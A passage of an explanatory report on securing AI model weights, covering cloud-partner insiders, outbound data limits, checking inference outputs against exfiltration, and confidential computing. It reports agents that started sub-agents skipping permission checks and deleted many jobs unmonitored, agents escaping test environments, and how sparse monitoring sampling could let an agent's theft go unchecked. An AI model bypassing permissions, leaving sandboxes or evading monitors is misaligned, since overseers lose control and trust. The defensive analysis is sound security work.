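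Weights are even harder to protect on a customer's own premises. Some customers want a model in their own building because they can't send their data outside it. The customer then has sole access to the machine and unlimited time to open the case or attach equipment, and the developer may not find out. The Mistral leak in 2024 came from a customer's employee.

A developer could supply a locked appliance that must obtain a new key from the developer at every restart. If the customer reported it stolen, the developer would refuse the key, and the encrypted weights on its drive would be useless. This wouldn't stop someone who read the weights while the appliance was running. The appliance also needs a connection to the developer, which the customers most concerned with keeping a model on site may not allow. For those customers, the safest choice is probably to install a less capable model, whose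 theft would matter less.

Government clouds are an intermediate case. Anthropic serves a national security version of Claude from Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, so these replicas would be much harder for an outsider to reach than public ones. But Anthropic said in February 2026 that it did not monitor how people used this version, so it would depend more on the government and Amazon to notice an attack through the model's interface.

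### The dispute over ASL-3 and cloud partners

In November 2025, people argued publicly about whom a developer trusts at its cloud providers. The argument concerned ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the protections that Anthropic applies mainly to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The company also had to document how models on a partner's machines met the standard.

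A critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions, so the critic inferred that many of their ordinary data centres held its weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, staff there could get almost unlimited physical access to a serving machine, alter the access logs, or divert a new replica to a different machine. The critic thought that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had helped write a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent this, and most of these protections were not yet standard in data centres.

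The critic did not expect such a theft, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. The critic objected that Anthropic's promise of protection from corporate espionage made no exception for the companies best placed to carry it out.

An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss particular partners. A colleague first argued that the threat was out of scope, because people at a partner company with authorised access also count as insiders. He later explained that he meant authorised access to the weights themselves, so partner employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know every detail of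 how it had checked its partners' controls.

Another participant defended the cloud companies, pointing out that someone standing next to a server can't necessarily read its memory. Amazon designed its Nitro system to give employees no technical means of accessing customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.

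The critic had the better argument about the wording, because Anthropic defined insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests its own staff. In May 2025, the month it released its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic widened the exclusion, which had explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company gives two reasons for the change. Large numbers of people are more likely to get an unguarded model by defeating its safeguards than by stealing it, and only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of theft. The second reason doesn't obviously extend to the staff of three of the world's largest companies.

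But this shows only that most cloud staff were in scope, which Anthropic's side eventually accepted. Whether the company broke its commitment depends on whether those staff could have extracted the weights. Outsiders can't tell, because the critic had no inside knowledge of the machines and Anthropic did not publish its evidence.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and either to keep its practices in line with its published risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes.

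Anthropic has moved its list of attackers to those risk reports. In February 2026, it still counted corporate espionage as in scope and excluded insiders with access to systems that process the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the same scope in the August report and added that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic does not seem to have clarified whether a cloud partner's employee can be an insider. It could resolve this by stating separately how it treats partner staff who are authorised to handle the weights, staff who can only reach the machines, and executives who could order either group to help them.

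### The model as a possible insider

A model does not gain access to its own weights just by running on a replica. The inference software reads the weights and produces text. If that text is a command, another program runs it, ideally on a separate machine. To copy its own weights, a model would have to break into the serving machine from outside or already have credentials for it.

The second route is more worrying because developers now give models jobs that human engineers used to do. An agent that maintains the serving software may need to read logs, change code and restart replicas. If it runs under an engineer's account, it has all of that engineer's access and can work much faster and through the night. Agents should have their own accounts, with no permission to read weights or release keys.

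In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues name the model as a possible insider but have not yet written measures specifically for that case. Their general rules on signed code and confined machines would still help, but less if people approve an agent's code without understanding it.

An incident in the August risk report shows how an agent can bypass ordinary controls without any apparent intention to steal. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Automated monitoring covered none of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared,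 whereas copying a file would have been much less noticeable.

Elsewhere, Anthropic checked 25% of the more consequential actions that agents took through its common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an agent needed 100 requests to steal something and Anthropic sampled each independently at 0.2%, it would have only an 18% chance of checking any of them. The reviewing model would then have to recognise the checked request as suspicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models, so the odds may now be better.

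The 2026 incidents in which agents left test environments show that models can attack real systems when a test is badly isolated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces all four of Anthropic's cases to evaluations built by one outside partner. There appear to be no reports that weights were copied in any of these incidents.

Under its current policy, Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work once models can automate research, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. The reviewing model would need protection from the agents it watches. Ideally, it would not share their weights, since copies of the same model might have the same blind spots or cooperate with each other.

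## Limiting outbound data in storage, training and serving

A limit on outbound data caps how much can leave the environment where a developer keeps its weights. It works the same way against an outside hacker, a bribed administrator and an AI agent with too many permissions, since all three would have to get the same 2 TB of weights through the same connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, makes the basic argument that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB of anything. This holds only for the connections that the limit covers, so the limit doesn't stop a thief who walks out with a drive.

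A developer can set the limit lower when less data has to leave for legitimate reasons, and the amount that has to leave differs greatly between storage, training and serving.

### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on outbound data along with Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls, many of which followed the established practice of other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic considered these limits more unusual and experimental. Model weights are much larger than most data that hackers steal, so limiting outbound traffic makes them slow to copy. A thief who tries to copy them faster produces unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block.

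Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's other security. It said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step towards this. Setting the limits also improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

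Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. In an update online by August 2026, Anthropic described prototype environments in which it had tested how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and said it planned to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The company does not appear to have published the size of its outbound limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

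### How long a theft would take

The calculation itself is simple:

T = S / (B × f)

*T* is the time the theft takes, *S* is the smallest usable size of the model, *B* is the amount of data that may leave per day, and *f* is the share of that data a thief could use. If the limit is 100 GB a day and a thief could use all of it, stealing the invented 2 TB model would take 20 days. If the thief could use only a tenth of it, the theft would take 200 days.

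*S* can be much smaller than the files on the developer's disks. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) find in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a model can be compressed heavily and remain usable, so a developer should leave a wide margin when it sets a limit. The examples here use an *S* of 2 TB. If *S* is smaller, the times in them shrink in proportion.

The range of possible limits is enormous. The right-hand column below assumes that a thief can use the whole connection:

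| Limit | Data per day | Time for 2 TB to leave |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 Gbps | 1,080 TB | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 Gbps | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbps | 1.08 TB | 1.9 days |
| 10 Mbps | 108 GB | 19 days |
| 1 Mbps | 10.8 GB | 185 days |

A delay protects the weights only if the developer has a reasonable chance of noticing the theft in the meantime. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of noticing on any given day. A thief who needs two days then has a 96% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 68% for 19 days and 2.4% for 185 days. But if the daily chance of detection is only 0.2%, a thief who needs 185 days has a 69% chance of finishing unnoticed. A developer with poor monitoring would gain much less from a strict limit.

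A stolen model may also be worth little by the time a thief has spent months or years collecting it, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out. If the developer replaces the model and removes the old weights from its serving machines before then, the thief may never be able to finish, unless they can get the rest from a forgotten copy.

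### Storage

Storage can have a very low outbound limit because almost no data needs to leave. An archive has to send out disk status and login records, which might take 1 GB a day. At that rate, 2 TB would take five and a half years to leave, and a full 14 TB checkpoint would take 38 years.

The same limit would prevent the developer from restoring a checkpoint over the network, so approved releases need another route. The simplest is to keep the archive inside the same boundary as the machines that will load the weights, as with the storage that first receives checkpoints during training.

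Outbound data is harder to limit for an archive in another building, because the developer has to make an exception to the limit whenever it needs a checkpoint. Raising the limit to 10 Gbps would let 14 TB through in about three hours, but an intruder could also send data out during that time. Approving a fixed amount of data for one destination is safer than raising the limit for everyone. If the allowance is exactly the size of the checkpoint, anything else an intruder sends to that destination uses up part of it, and somebody should notice that the checkpoint has arrived incomplete. Two people could approve the allowance and the decryption key together.

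When the developer rents storage, it can limit only the traffic it controls. A cloud provider may copy files between its own buildings to protect against a fire or a power cut, and the developer's limit would not apply to that traffic.

### Training at one site and at several

Very little of the traffic in a single-site training run has to leave the cluster. Engineers mainly need measurements of how fast the model is improving, how hot the machines are and which ones have failed.

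If each of 16,000 accelerators sends out 1 KB of measurements every second, the cluster sends 1.38 TB a day, which is more than half the size of the 2 TB of weights. A limit that allowed this would hardly slow a thief. The developer can instead process the measurements inside the boundary and send out only averages and alarms. If those need only 5 GB a day and the limit is set at that level, the weights would take 400 days to send out.

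A thief who needs 400 days cannot finish copying the changing weights during a 90-day training run, but could still copy an old checkpoint if the thief can access one. If other machines will serve the finished weights, the weights must leave the cluster, and the developer can treat that transfer as another approved exception.

Training at several sites removes most of this advantage, because a limit low enough to delay theft would also stop the exchanges between the sites. The developer can still limit all other traffic. For example, it could allow full speed only between the encryption devices at two sites and let all other destinations share 5 GB a day. That would slow an intruder sending the weights straight to an outside server, but not one who had also broken into the other site and found a less restricted outbound connection there.

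### When the answers outgrow the model

Outbound data is hardest to limit during serving because the service has to send answers to users. Rinberg and colleagues put the most information a token can carry at about 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a 500-token answer contains at most about 1 KB. The invented model's weights are as large as two billion such answers, but a popular service may send that many within days.

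Figures for the traffic of real services are rough, and the ones here are planning figures, not measurements of one company's service. Rinberg and colleagues write that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres, and for one calculation they assume 1 TB of text a day. At 2 bytes per token, 1 TB is 500 billion tokens, and two days of such traffic would equal the 2 TB of weights. At 300 GB a day, it would take about a week.

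In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The requirement is part of SC-7(10), a control that covers the theft of data over a network. They want the limit to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. They assume that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and say that developers need other controls where this is not true.

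Whether the condition holds depends on the period measured, because the weights have a fixed size while the outputs keep accumulating. The developer therefore has to compare the size of the weights with all the data that leaves during the time it wants a theft to take. Thiergart and colleagues let the developer choose that time.

Suppose a developer uses the invented model only for its own research and runs 16 replicas, each producing 10,000 tokens per second across all its users. Together the replicas produce 13.8 billion tokens a day, or 27.6 GB. Over a year that comes to 10 TB, five times the 2 TB of weights. If the outbound limit allowed for all of this traffic and a thief could use it, the thief could take the weights in 72 days. A developer that wanted a theft to take a year would not meet the SL5 condition.

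The draft suggests several ways to send less. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the developer can remove this reasoning inside the enclave. It can also combine results before sending them, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* adds that text is generally easier to compress than model weights, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a lower limit. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning and the remaining text shrinks to a quarter of its size, the figures change like this:

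| What leaves the enclave | Data per day | Time for 2 TB to leave |
|---|---:|---:|
| All tokens | 27.6 GB | 72 days |
| Answers without the reasoning | 2.8 GB | 2 years |
| Compressed answers without the reasoning | 0.7 GB | 8 years |

So the condition can hold for internal use, but only if the developer designs the service around it. Researchers would lose some convenience, since the model's reasoning often helps them understand why it gave a particular answer, but they could still read the reasoning on a machine inside the enclave.

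*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker "gateway" model outside, which would write the full text for the user. Thiergart and colleagues have a similar idea for automated research, in which the protected model sends out a high-level experiment plan and less capable models carry it out. The result would probably be somewhat worse than if the strongest model did all the work, by an amount that would vary with the task.

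A public service running 500 replicas of the invented model at the same speed would produce 432 billion tokens, or 864 GB, a day. Its output would match the size of the weights in 2.3 days and reach more than 150 times that size in a year. Removing the reasoning and compressing the rest would extend the 2.3 days to about three months, which helps but is still well short of a year. Without other controls, the service would clearly fail the SL5 condition. This does not contradict the draft, which does not cover public services, but developers cannot simply apply SC-7(10) to their products and expect the same protection.

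Products that send more than text make the problem worse. A 1 MB picture takes as much data as 500,000 tokens. Even text can use far more data than it needs, because a service may send each token in a separate message with its own formatting. If each message were 200 bytes, the traffic would be 100 times the size of the tokens. The developer could send bare tokens across the boundary and add the formatting outside.

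### Limits for each machine and for the whole fleet

A serving fleet needs limits at two levels, because either one alone is easy to get around. With only a limit on each machine, an attacker who controls many machines can take a small part of the weights from each. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the invented model, that is 200 MB per server. If every server could send 1 GB a day, the attacker would have the whole model in less than five hours.

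A limit on each machine prevents one compromised machine from using the allowance of all the others, which it could do if only the whole fleet were limited. The fleet of 500 replicas needs an allowance of 864 GB a day. If ordinary users needed only half of that on a quiet day, a thief on a single machine could send the other 432 GB, and at that rate would have the full model in under five days.

If each replica can send only the 1.7 GB a day that it needs, the time depends on how many a thief controls:

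| Replicas under the thief's control | Data per day | Time for 2 TB to leave |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.7 GB | 3.2 years |
| 16 | 27.6 GB | 72 days |
| 500 | 864 GB | 2.3 days |

Limits on individual machines therefore work well against someone who has broken into one or two of them, such as a corrupt technician, but badly against a flaw in the shared serving software, which exposes every replica at once. The fleet-wide limit has to deal with that case, and it can't be lower than the amount of outbound data customers need.

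If the developer gives each new replica its own outbound data allowance as the service grows, an intruder who can start replicas can raise the total limit. It would be safer to give each site a total that does not change automatically. A developer that uses several cloud providers has no single boundary at which to measure the whole fleet, so it would have to divide the total between sites and add up the outbound data from all of them. The division would sometimes be wrong, and one site would then turn customers away while another had unused allowance.

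Speed limits and daily limits on outbound data catch different kinds of theft. The speed limit has to allow for the busiest hour. If that hour is three times as busy as the average, a thief could use the spare capacity in quieter hours to bring the day's traffic to three times its normal amount without exceeding the speed limit. A daily limit would catch this, and the speed limit prevents a thief from using the whole daily allowance within minutes.

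Somebody must be able to raise the limits when demand grows, and an attacker would try to get the same power. Limits rarely need raising, so developers can require two people to approve each increase. Developers can also test the limits by trying to send a dummy file as large as the model out of each environment and recording how much gets through before anyone notices. The NIST control on which Thiergart and colleagues base SC-7(10) requires organisations to run exfiltration tests at intervals they choose.

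### Checking answers by recomputing them

Even if the answers have to leave the servers, a developer can reduce *f*, the share of the traffic that a thief could use. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose doing this by checking whether the model produced the answers that its servers sent.

The paper describes the problem as a security game. An attacker has taken over the serving machine and can change any answer before it leaves. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, representing the weights, and writes an answer. A checker, called a warden, either flags the answer or lets it pass. The attacker wins if the answer passes and an accomplice outside can work out the entire string from it. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning barely above the 1 in 2ⁿ chance of guessing the string.

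Real weights can be compressed, unlike a random string. The game therefore bounds how many bits get out, and a developer still has to estimate *S* to convert that bound into a time.

The proposed warden relies on how language models choose words. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If the answer that left the building differs from the second computer's answer, something has changed it.

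The match is not quite perfect, because accelerators may add numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different rounding errors. Most tokens are unaffected, but the errors can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In the researchers' experiments, this was possible for only about 2% of tokens. The warden therefore estimates how likely an honest run would have been to choose each token, and flags those that are too unlikely.

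The system that passes on requests would log each question and answer with the seed and the model version. An isolated verification server would then recompute a random sample of the answers. Checking an answer takes less computing power than writing it, because a model can check every token of a finished text in one pass but has to write new text one token at a time. A sample is enough to catch a thief who moves data quickly. If 1% of messages contained stolen data, 460 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one. A thief could put data in fewer messages, but the theft would take correspondingly longer.

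#### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen1.5 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave the models 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and generated up to 500 tokens per prompt. They then counted how many different tokens the warden would have accepted at each point, rather than simulating particular attacks. This count gives an upper limit on how much information any attack could get past the warden.

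For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the limit was below 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry. That makes *f* less than 0.005 and a theft more than 200 times slower. The researchers calculate that stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. For the 500 replicas of the invented model, the time would rise from 2.3 days to about 15 months, or to a little under four months if the smallest usable size were a quarter of 2 TB.

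The paper gives the daily traffic in its one-day example as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but it almost certainly means 1,000 gigabytes. At 1,000 gigabits (125 GB) a day, a 1 TB model would take eight days to send out rather than one. The 200-fold slowdown is the same either way.

The rate of false alarms is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of results gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The lower figure is perhaps more likely, since the paper's charts show the rate in per cent. If errors were independent, 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one wrongly flagged token at the higher rate, compared with 5% at the lower one. At 1%, a developer couldn't block every answer with a flagged token and would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. The researchers leave the choice of method to the developer.

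#### Assumptions and limits

The 0.5% figure holds only if the verification server runs the correct code and the logs match the outgoing traffic exactly. If an attacker could send unlogged answers, or predict which answers the server would check, the unchecked answers would be unprotected. The figure also depends on every outgoing message matching an incoming request and on nothing leaking through other signals, such as message timing.

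Control over the seed also matters, but the paper is inconsistent about it. Its main description of the threat lets outside users choose seeds, while an appendix assumes that attackers cannot influence them and warns that the protection weakens sharply if they can. It is safer to follow the appendix, and the paper also recommends elsewhere that services not let users set seeds.

An attacker who can take over the serving machines might also be able to take over the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware with simpler code, possibly under a different team. The server doesn't have to be fast, and it needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer. Its outbound limit can therefore be almost as low as an archive's, even though it holds a full copy of the weights.

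It is uncertain how well the method would work on a large commercial service. The invented model is more than 30 times the size of the largest one tested, and busy services are less predictable than a laboratory machine. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5% of the points in its answers had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment. Every such point gives an attacker some room to hide data, so *f* could be higher in a real service than in the tests. An attacker might also find prompts that leave more room than ordinary conversations do. The researchers did not test the method with a small model drafting text for the large one, which many services use to speed up inference.

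The method also applies almost entirely to serving. It works because a model's weights, the question and the seed determine its answers. To check traffic between two training sites this way, a developer would have to repeat part of the training, which would take far more computation. Stored weights don't need such a check, because the developer can block the traffic. Even in serving, the check covers only the answers, so a thief could still steal the weights through an employee's account or a backup.

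Anthropic's update describes a similar system, a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The check could also help detect an altered model. The prototype is some evidence that the idea is practical at commercial scale, but it does not show how much of the traffic Anthropic could feasibly check, or how large *f* would be for its models.

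## Encrypting weights in storage, training and serving

Encryption makes a stolen copy of the weights useless to anyone without the key, whereas a limit on outbound data slows the theft. Encryption works best in storage, where nothing has to read the weights. During training and serving, the accelerators need the weights in readable form, so encryption can protect them only on their way to the chip. The developer also has to control what else can read the chip's memory.

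### Stored files

Encrypting a stored file means the developer has to guard a 256-bit key instead of 2 TB of weights. The key is only 32 bytes, so it fits easily inside a hardware security module.

Encryption protects weights from thieves who get only the encrypted file. They might steal a backup drive, find a disk that a contractor failed to shred, or work for a cloud provider and copy the file from its storage. Encryption also protects the extra copies that backup software makes, as long as the software copies the file in encrypted form.

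Encryption doesn't stop a thief who can use the key, and the thief may not need to be an authorised user to begin with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the access rules to give themselves permission to decrypt. Anyone who can change those rules therefore needs as much scrutiny as the users already authorised to decrypt the weights.

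A limit on outbound data does little to protect keys. Even at 1 GB a day, a 32-byte key would take about three milliseconds to leave, and an attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline until somebody needs to decrypt the weights.

A thief who steals an encrypted file can keep it and decrypt it later if someone breaks into the key system, finds a flaw in the encryption method or builds a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. The model may be out of date by then, which would matter more to a competitor than to someone who wants a dangerous capability the model already has.

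### Confidential computing

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read any program's memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine between customers. Anyone who controls either one can copy the weights once they are decrypted.

Confidential computing removes that access by using hardware-isolated memory, called a *trusted execution environment*. This memory can hold one program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

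Pattern Labs and Anthropic design their system around three parties that don't trust each other. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, usually a customer, wants to keep questions and answers secret. The service provider wants to host the model while assuring both owners that it can't see their secrets. A system can protect the weights, the customer's data or both, but each goal needs its own design.

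#### Starting a confidential replica

For the weights, a replica starts roughly like this:

1. **Building the program.** The developer writes a program that can load and run a model, and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The program contains no secrets, so the cloud provider can inspect it too.
2. **Measured start-up.** The processor loads the program into protected memory and takes its own fingerprint of what it has loaded. The accelerator starts in its confidential mode.
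3. **Attestation.** The processor and the accelerator each sign a report of what they are and what they are running. The processor's report includes a new public key, whose private half never leaves the protected memory.
4. **Key release.** The developer's key system checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key, so that only this copy of the program can open it.
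5. **Decryption.** The program fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them in protected memory.
6. **Transfer to the accelerator.** The program encrypts the weights again for the trip across the machine, and the accelerator decrypts them in its own memory.

Throughout this process, the host's ordinary software carries only encrypted data, so an administrator who copies it gets nothing useful. If an administrator alters the program, its fingerprint changes and the key system does not release the key.

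The sixth step is necessary because most current designs use two protected environments, one on the processor and one on the accelerator. In a simpler design, the accelerator alone would obtain the key and decrypt the weights, so the decrypted weights would never reach the processor. With two environments, a flaw in the processor's protection can expose the weights even if the accelerator's protection has no flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that the protected virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before it reaches the accelerator and also has full control over the accelerator's configuration.

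NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. If an attacker took over the program a week later, the report that the key system had already accepted would not show it. Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous attestation at SL5, with logs that reveal any tampering.

#### What can go wrong in a genuine environment

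A program can pass attestation and still leak the weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of confidential computing, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If a bug lets an attacker take control of a serving program by sending it a malicious question, the attacker can read the weights in protected memory and send them out in the answers. Confidential computing therefore doesn't replace a limit on outbound data.

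Encryption during serving could make outgoing answers harder to check. Customers who want privacy may ask for encryption from their own computers to the protected memory. A verification server outside that memory could not read the answers it was supposed to recompute. The developer could put the verification server in its own protected environment, but would have to persuade customers to trust that environment too.

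Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into those that come with the technology and those that a developer introduces when building the system. The developer can do little about the first group except install updates and look for flaws, since it includes faulty chips, malicious components and broken cryptography. The second group includes several mistakes that would defeat the whole scheme:

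- **Leaving old versions on the approved list.** If the developer replaces a program because of a security flaw but forgets to withdraw its approval, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.
- **Accepting debug mode.** Engineers can look inside a protected program that runs in debug mode, and so can an attacker if the key system releases keys to it.
- **Trusting a compromised build machine.** Malicious code that enters while the developer is building the program becomes part of the approved fingerprint. To detect this, two parties can build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results.

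NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application flaws, network connections between applications, and attacks on availability from the company's software protections. An operator can still switch off a replica, for example, but doing so would not give the operator the weights.

### Confidential training

Training needs the same protections across far more machines. A serving replica may use 8 or 16 accelerators, while the hypothetical training run uses 16,000. If an attacker passes off their own device as one of these accelerators, the others will send it gradients and perhaps weights.

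The draft SL5 rule requiring accelerators to authenticate each other guards against this. Thiergart and colleagues specify that accelerators must do so without relying on their hosts to confirm their identity. Each accelerator therefore needs an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip, in storage the host cannot read. The encryption on the links between accelerators must also make any changes to the data detectable.

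Before an accelerator decrypts incoming data, it must block the host's access to the memory it is about to use. When it exports a checkpoint or other data, it must finish encrypting before it restores the host's access. If these steps happened in the wrong order, the host could briefly read the weights at every checkpoint.

Frequent code changes also make attestation harder to manage. Every new version of the training program has a new fingerprint, which the key system will reject until somebody approves it. If engineers change the code three times a day, a 90-day run needs 270 approvals, and the developer has to withdraw old approvals during the run. Accepting any program that carries the developer's signature would be easier, but attestation would then prove only that somebody with access to the signing system had signed the code, and a flawed version from the first week would still pass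 in the last week.

Engineers also lose detailed profiling of the accelerators. Confidential mode disabled it in tests by Asad and Grunseid (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), because the measurements could leak protected data. This is a minor nuisance for a stable serving program but a bigger one for a training team trying to find out why a run has slowed down.

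#### Current chips and the SL5 requirements

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators meet some of the draft SL5 requirements. The table compares the draft with the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues identify and the link encryption that NVIDIA describes:

| SL5 requirement | Current position |
|---|---|
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory, whatever the host does | Blackwell relies on the processor's protected environment |
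| The accelerator runs only signed code | Blackwell's code checks also rely on the processor |
| Links between accelerators are encrypted | Available for up to eight accelerators with NVIDIA's NVLink |
| Tamper protection covers every place where data is unencrypted | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
| Approved operations cannot be combined to leak data | Current chips have no mechanism for this |

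Dependence on the processor is a serious gap because the developer must also trust a second company's chip, which has its own flaws. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues, as evidence that an accelerator can protect itself without relying on the processor. But Ascend-CC is still far from a product, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5 as an open question.

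The draft also requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, rather than rely on manufacturers' claims. The tests must confirm that the accelerators prevent the host from accessing their memory, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned code.

### What encryption costs

Encrypting stored weights takes little computation. Asad and Grunseid report that a single core of their server's processor could encrypt about 13.9 GB per second, so 2 TB would take less than two and a half minutes. The overhead of encryption while weights are in use varies much more and depends on the software as well as the hardware.

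An early study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), had encouraging results with three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, run on single accelerators from NVIDIA's previous generation. Confidential mode slowed text generation by 7% for the smallest model on an H100, and by almost nothing for the largest. A larger model spends more time computing for each piece of data that crosses the encrypted connection, so encryption adds proportionally less time. But the tests used only one accelerator at a time, so they could not measure how much encrypting the links between accelerators would slow generation.

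Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight newer B200 accelerators and an Intel processor, running the same work with confidential mode on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they also report some very high ones. NVIDIA has published its own tests on the still newer B300.

| Source | Hardware | Model and task | Speed lost or time added |
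|---|---|---|---:|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | 8 to 70 billion parameters, serving | About 0–9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B, serving | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), serving | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, serving | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit training | 13% |
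| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, 8-bit training | 24% |
| NVIDIA (vendor's figures) | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, serving | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results showed a loss of 2% or less. The median loss was 3.5%, which is still small and close to what Asad and Grunseid found on well-configured servers.

#### Why the serving results differ so much

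Most of the 34–39% loss came from software that wasn't designed for confidential mode. Normally, the server copies each new token back to the processor while the accelerator starts on the next one. Confidential mode made the accelerator wait for the copy to finish. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, a 72-billion-parameter model typically lost about 1% of its speed, and 6.5% in the worst case.

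Confidential mode also slows the commands that the processor sends to the accelerator, because they have to cross an encrypted channel. Each command took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. One server sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, so the delay added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5. Sending many commands in a single bundle removes most of this delay. In an artificial test, it reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

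The slowdown from encrypting links between accelerators is harder to reduce with software. It is greatest while the model processes the prompt, because the accelerators then exchange a lot of data at once. In one series of tests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed when its answers were 256 tokens long but only 1.1% at 2,048 tokens, because the slowdown in processing the prompt was spread over a longer answer.

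A service with 500 replicas would need about 16 more to serve the same customers after a 3% loss, and about 270 more after a 35% loss. A developer with badly configured software would therefore pay for much more hardware and have many more copies of the weights to protect.

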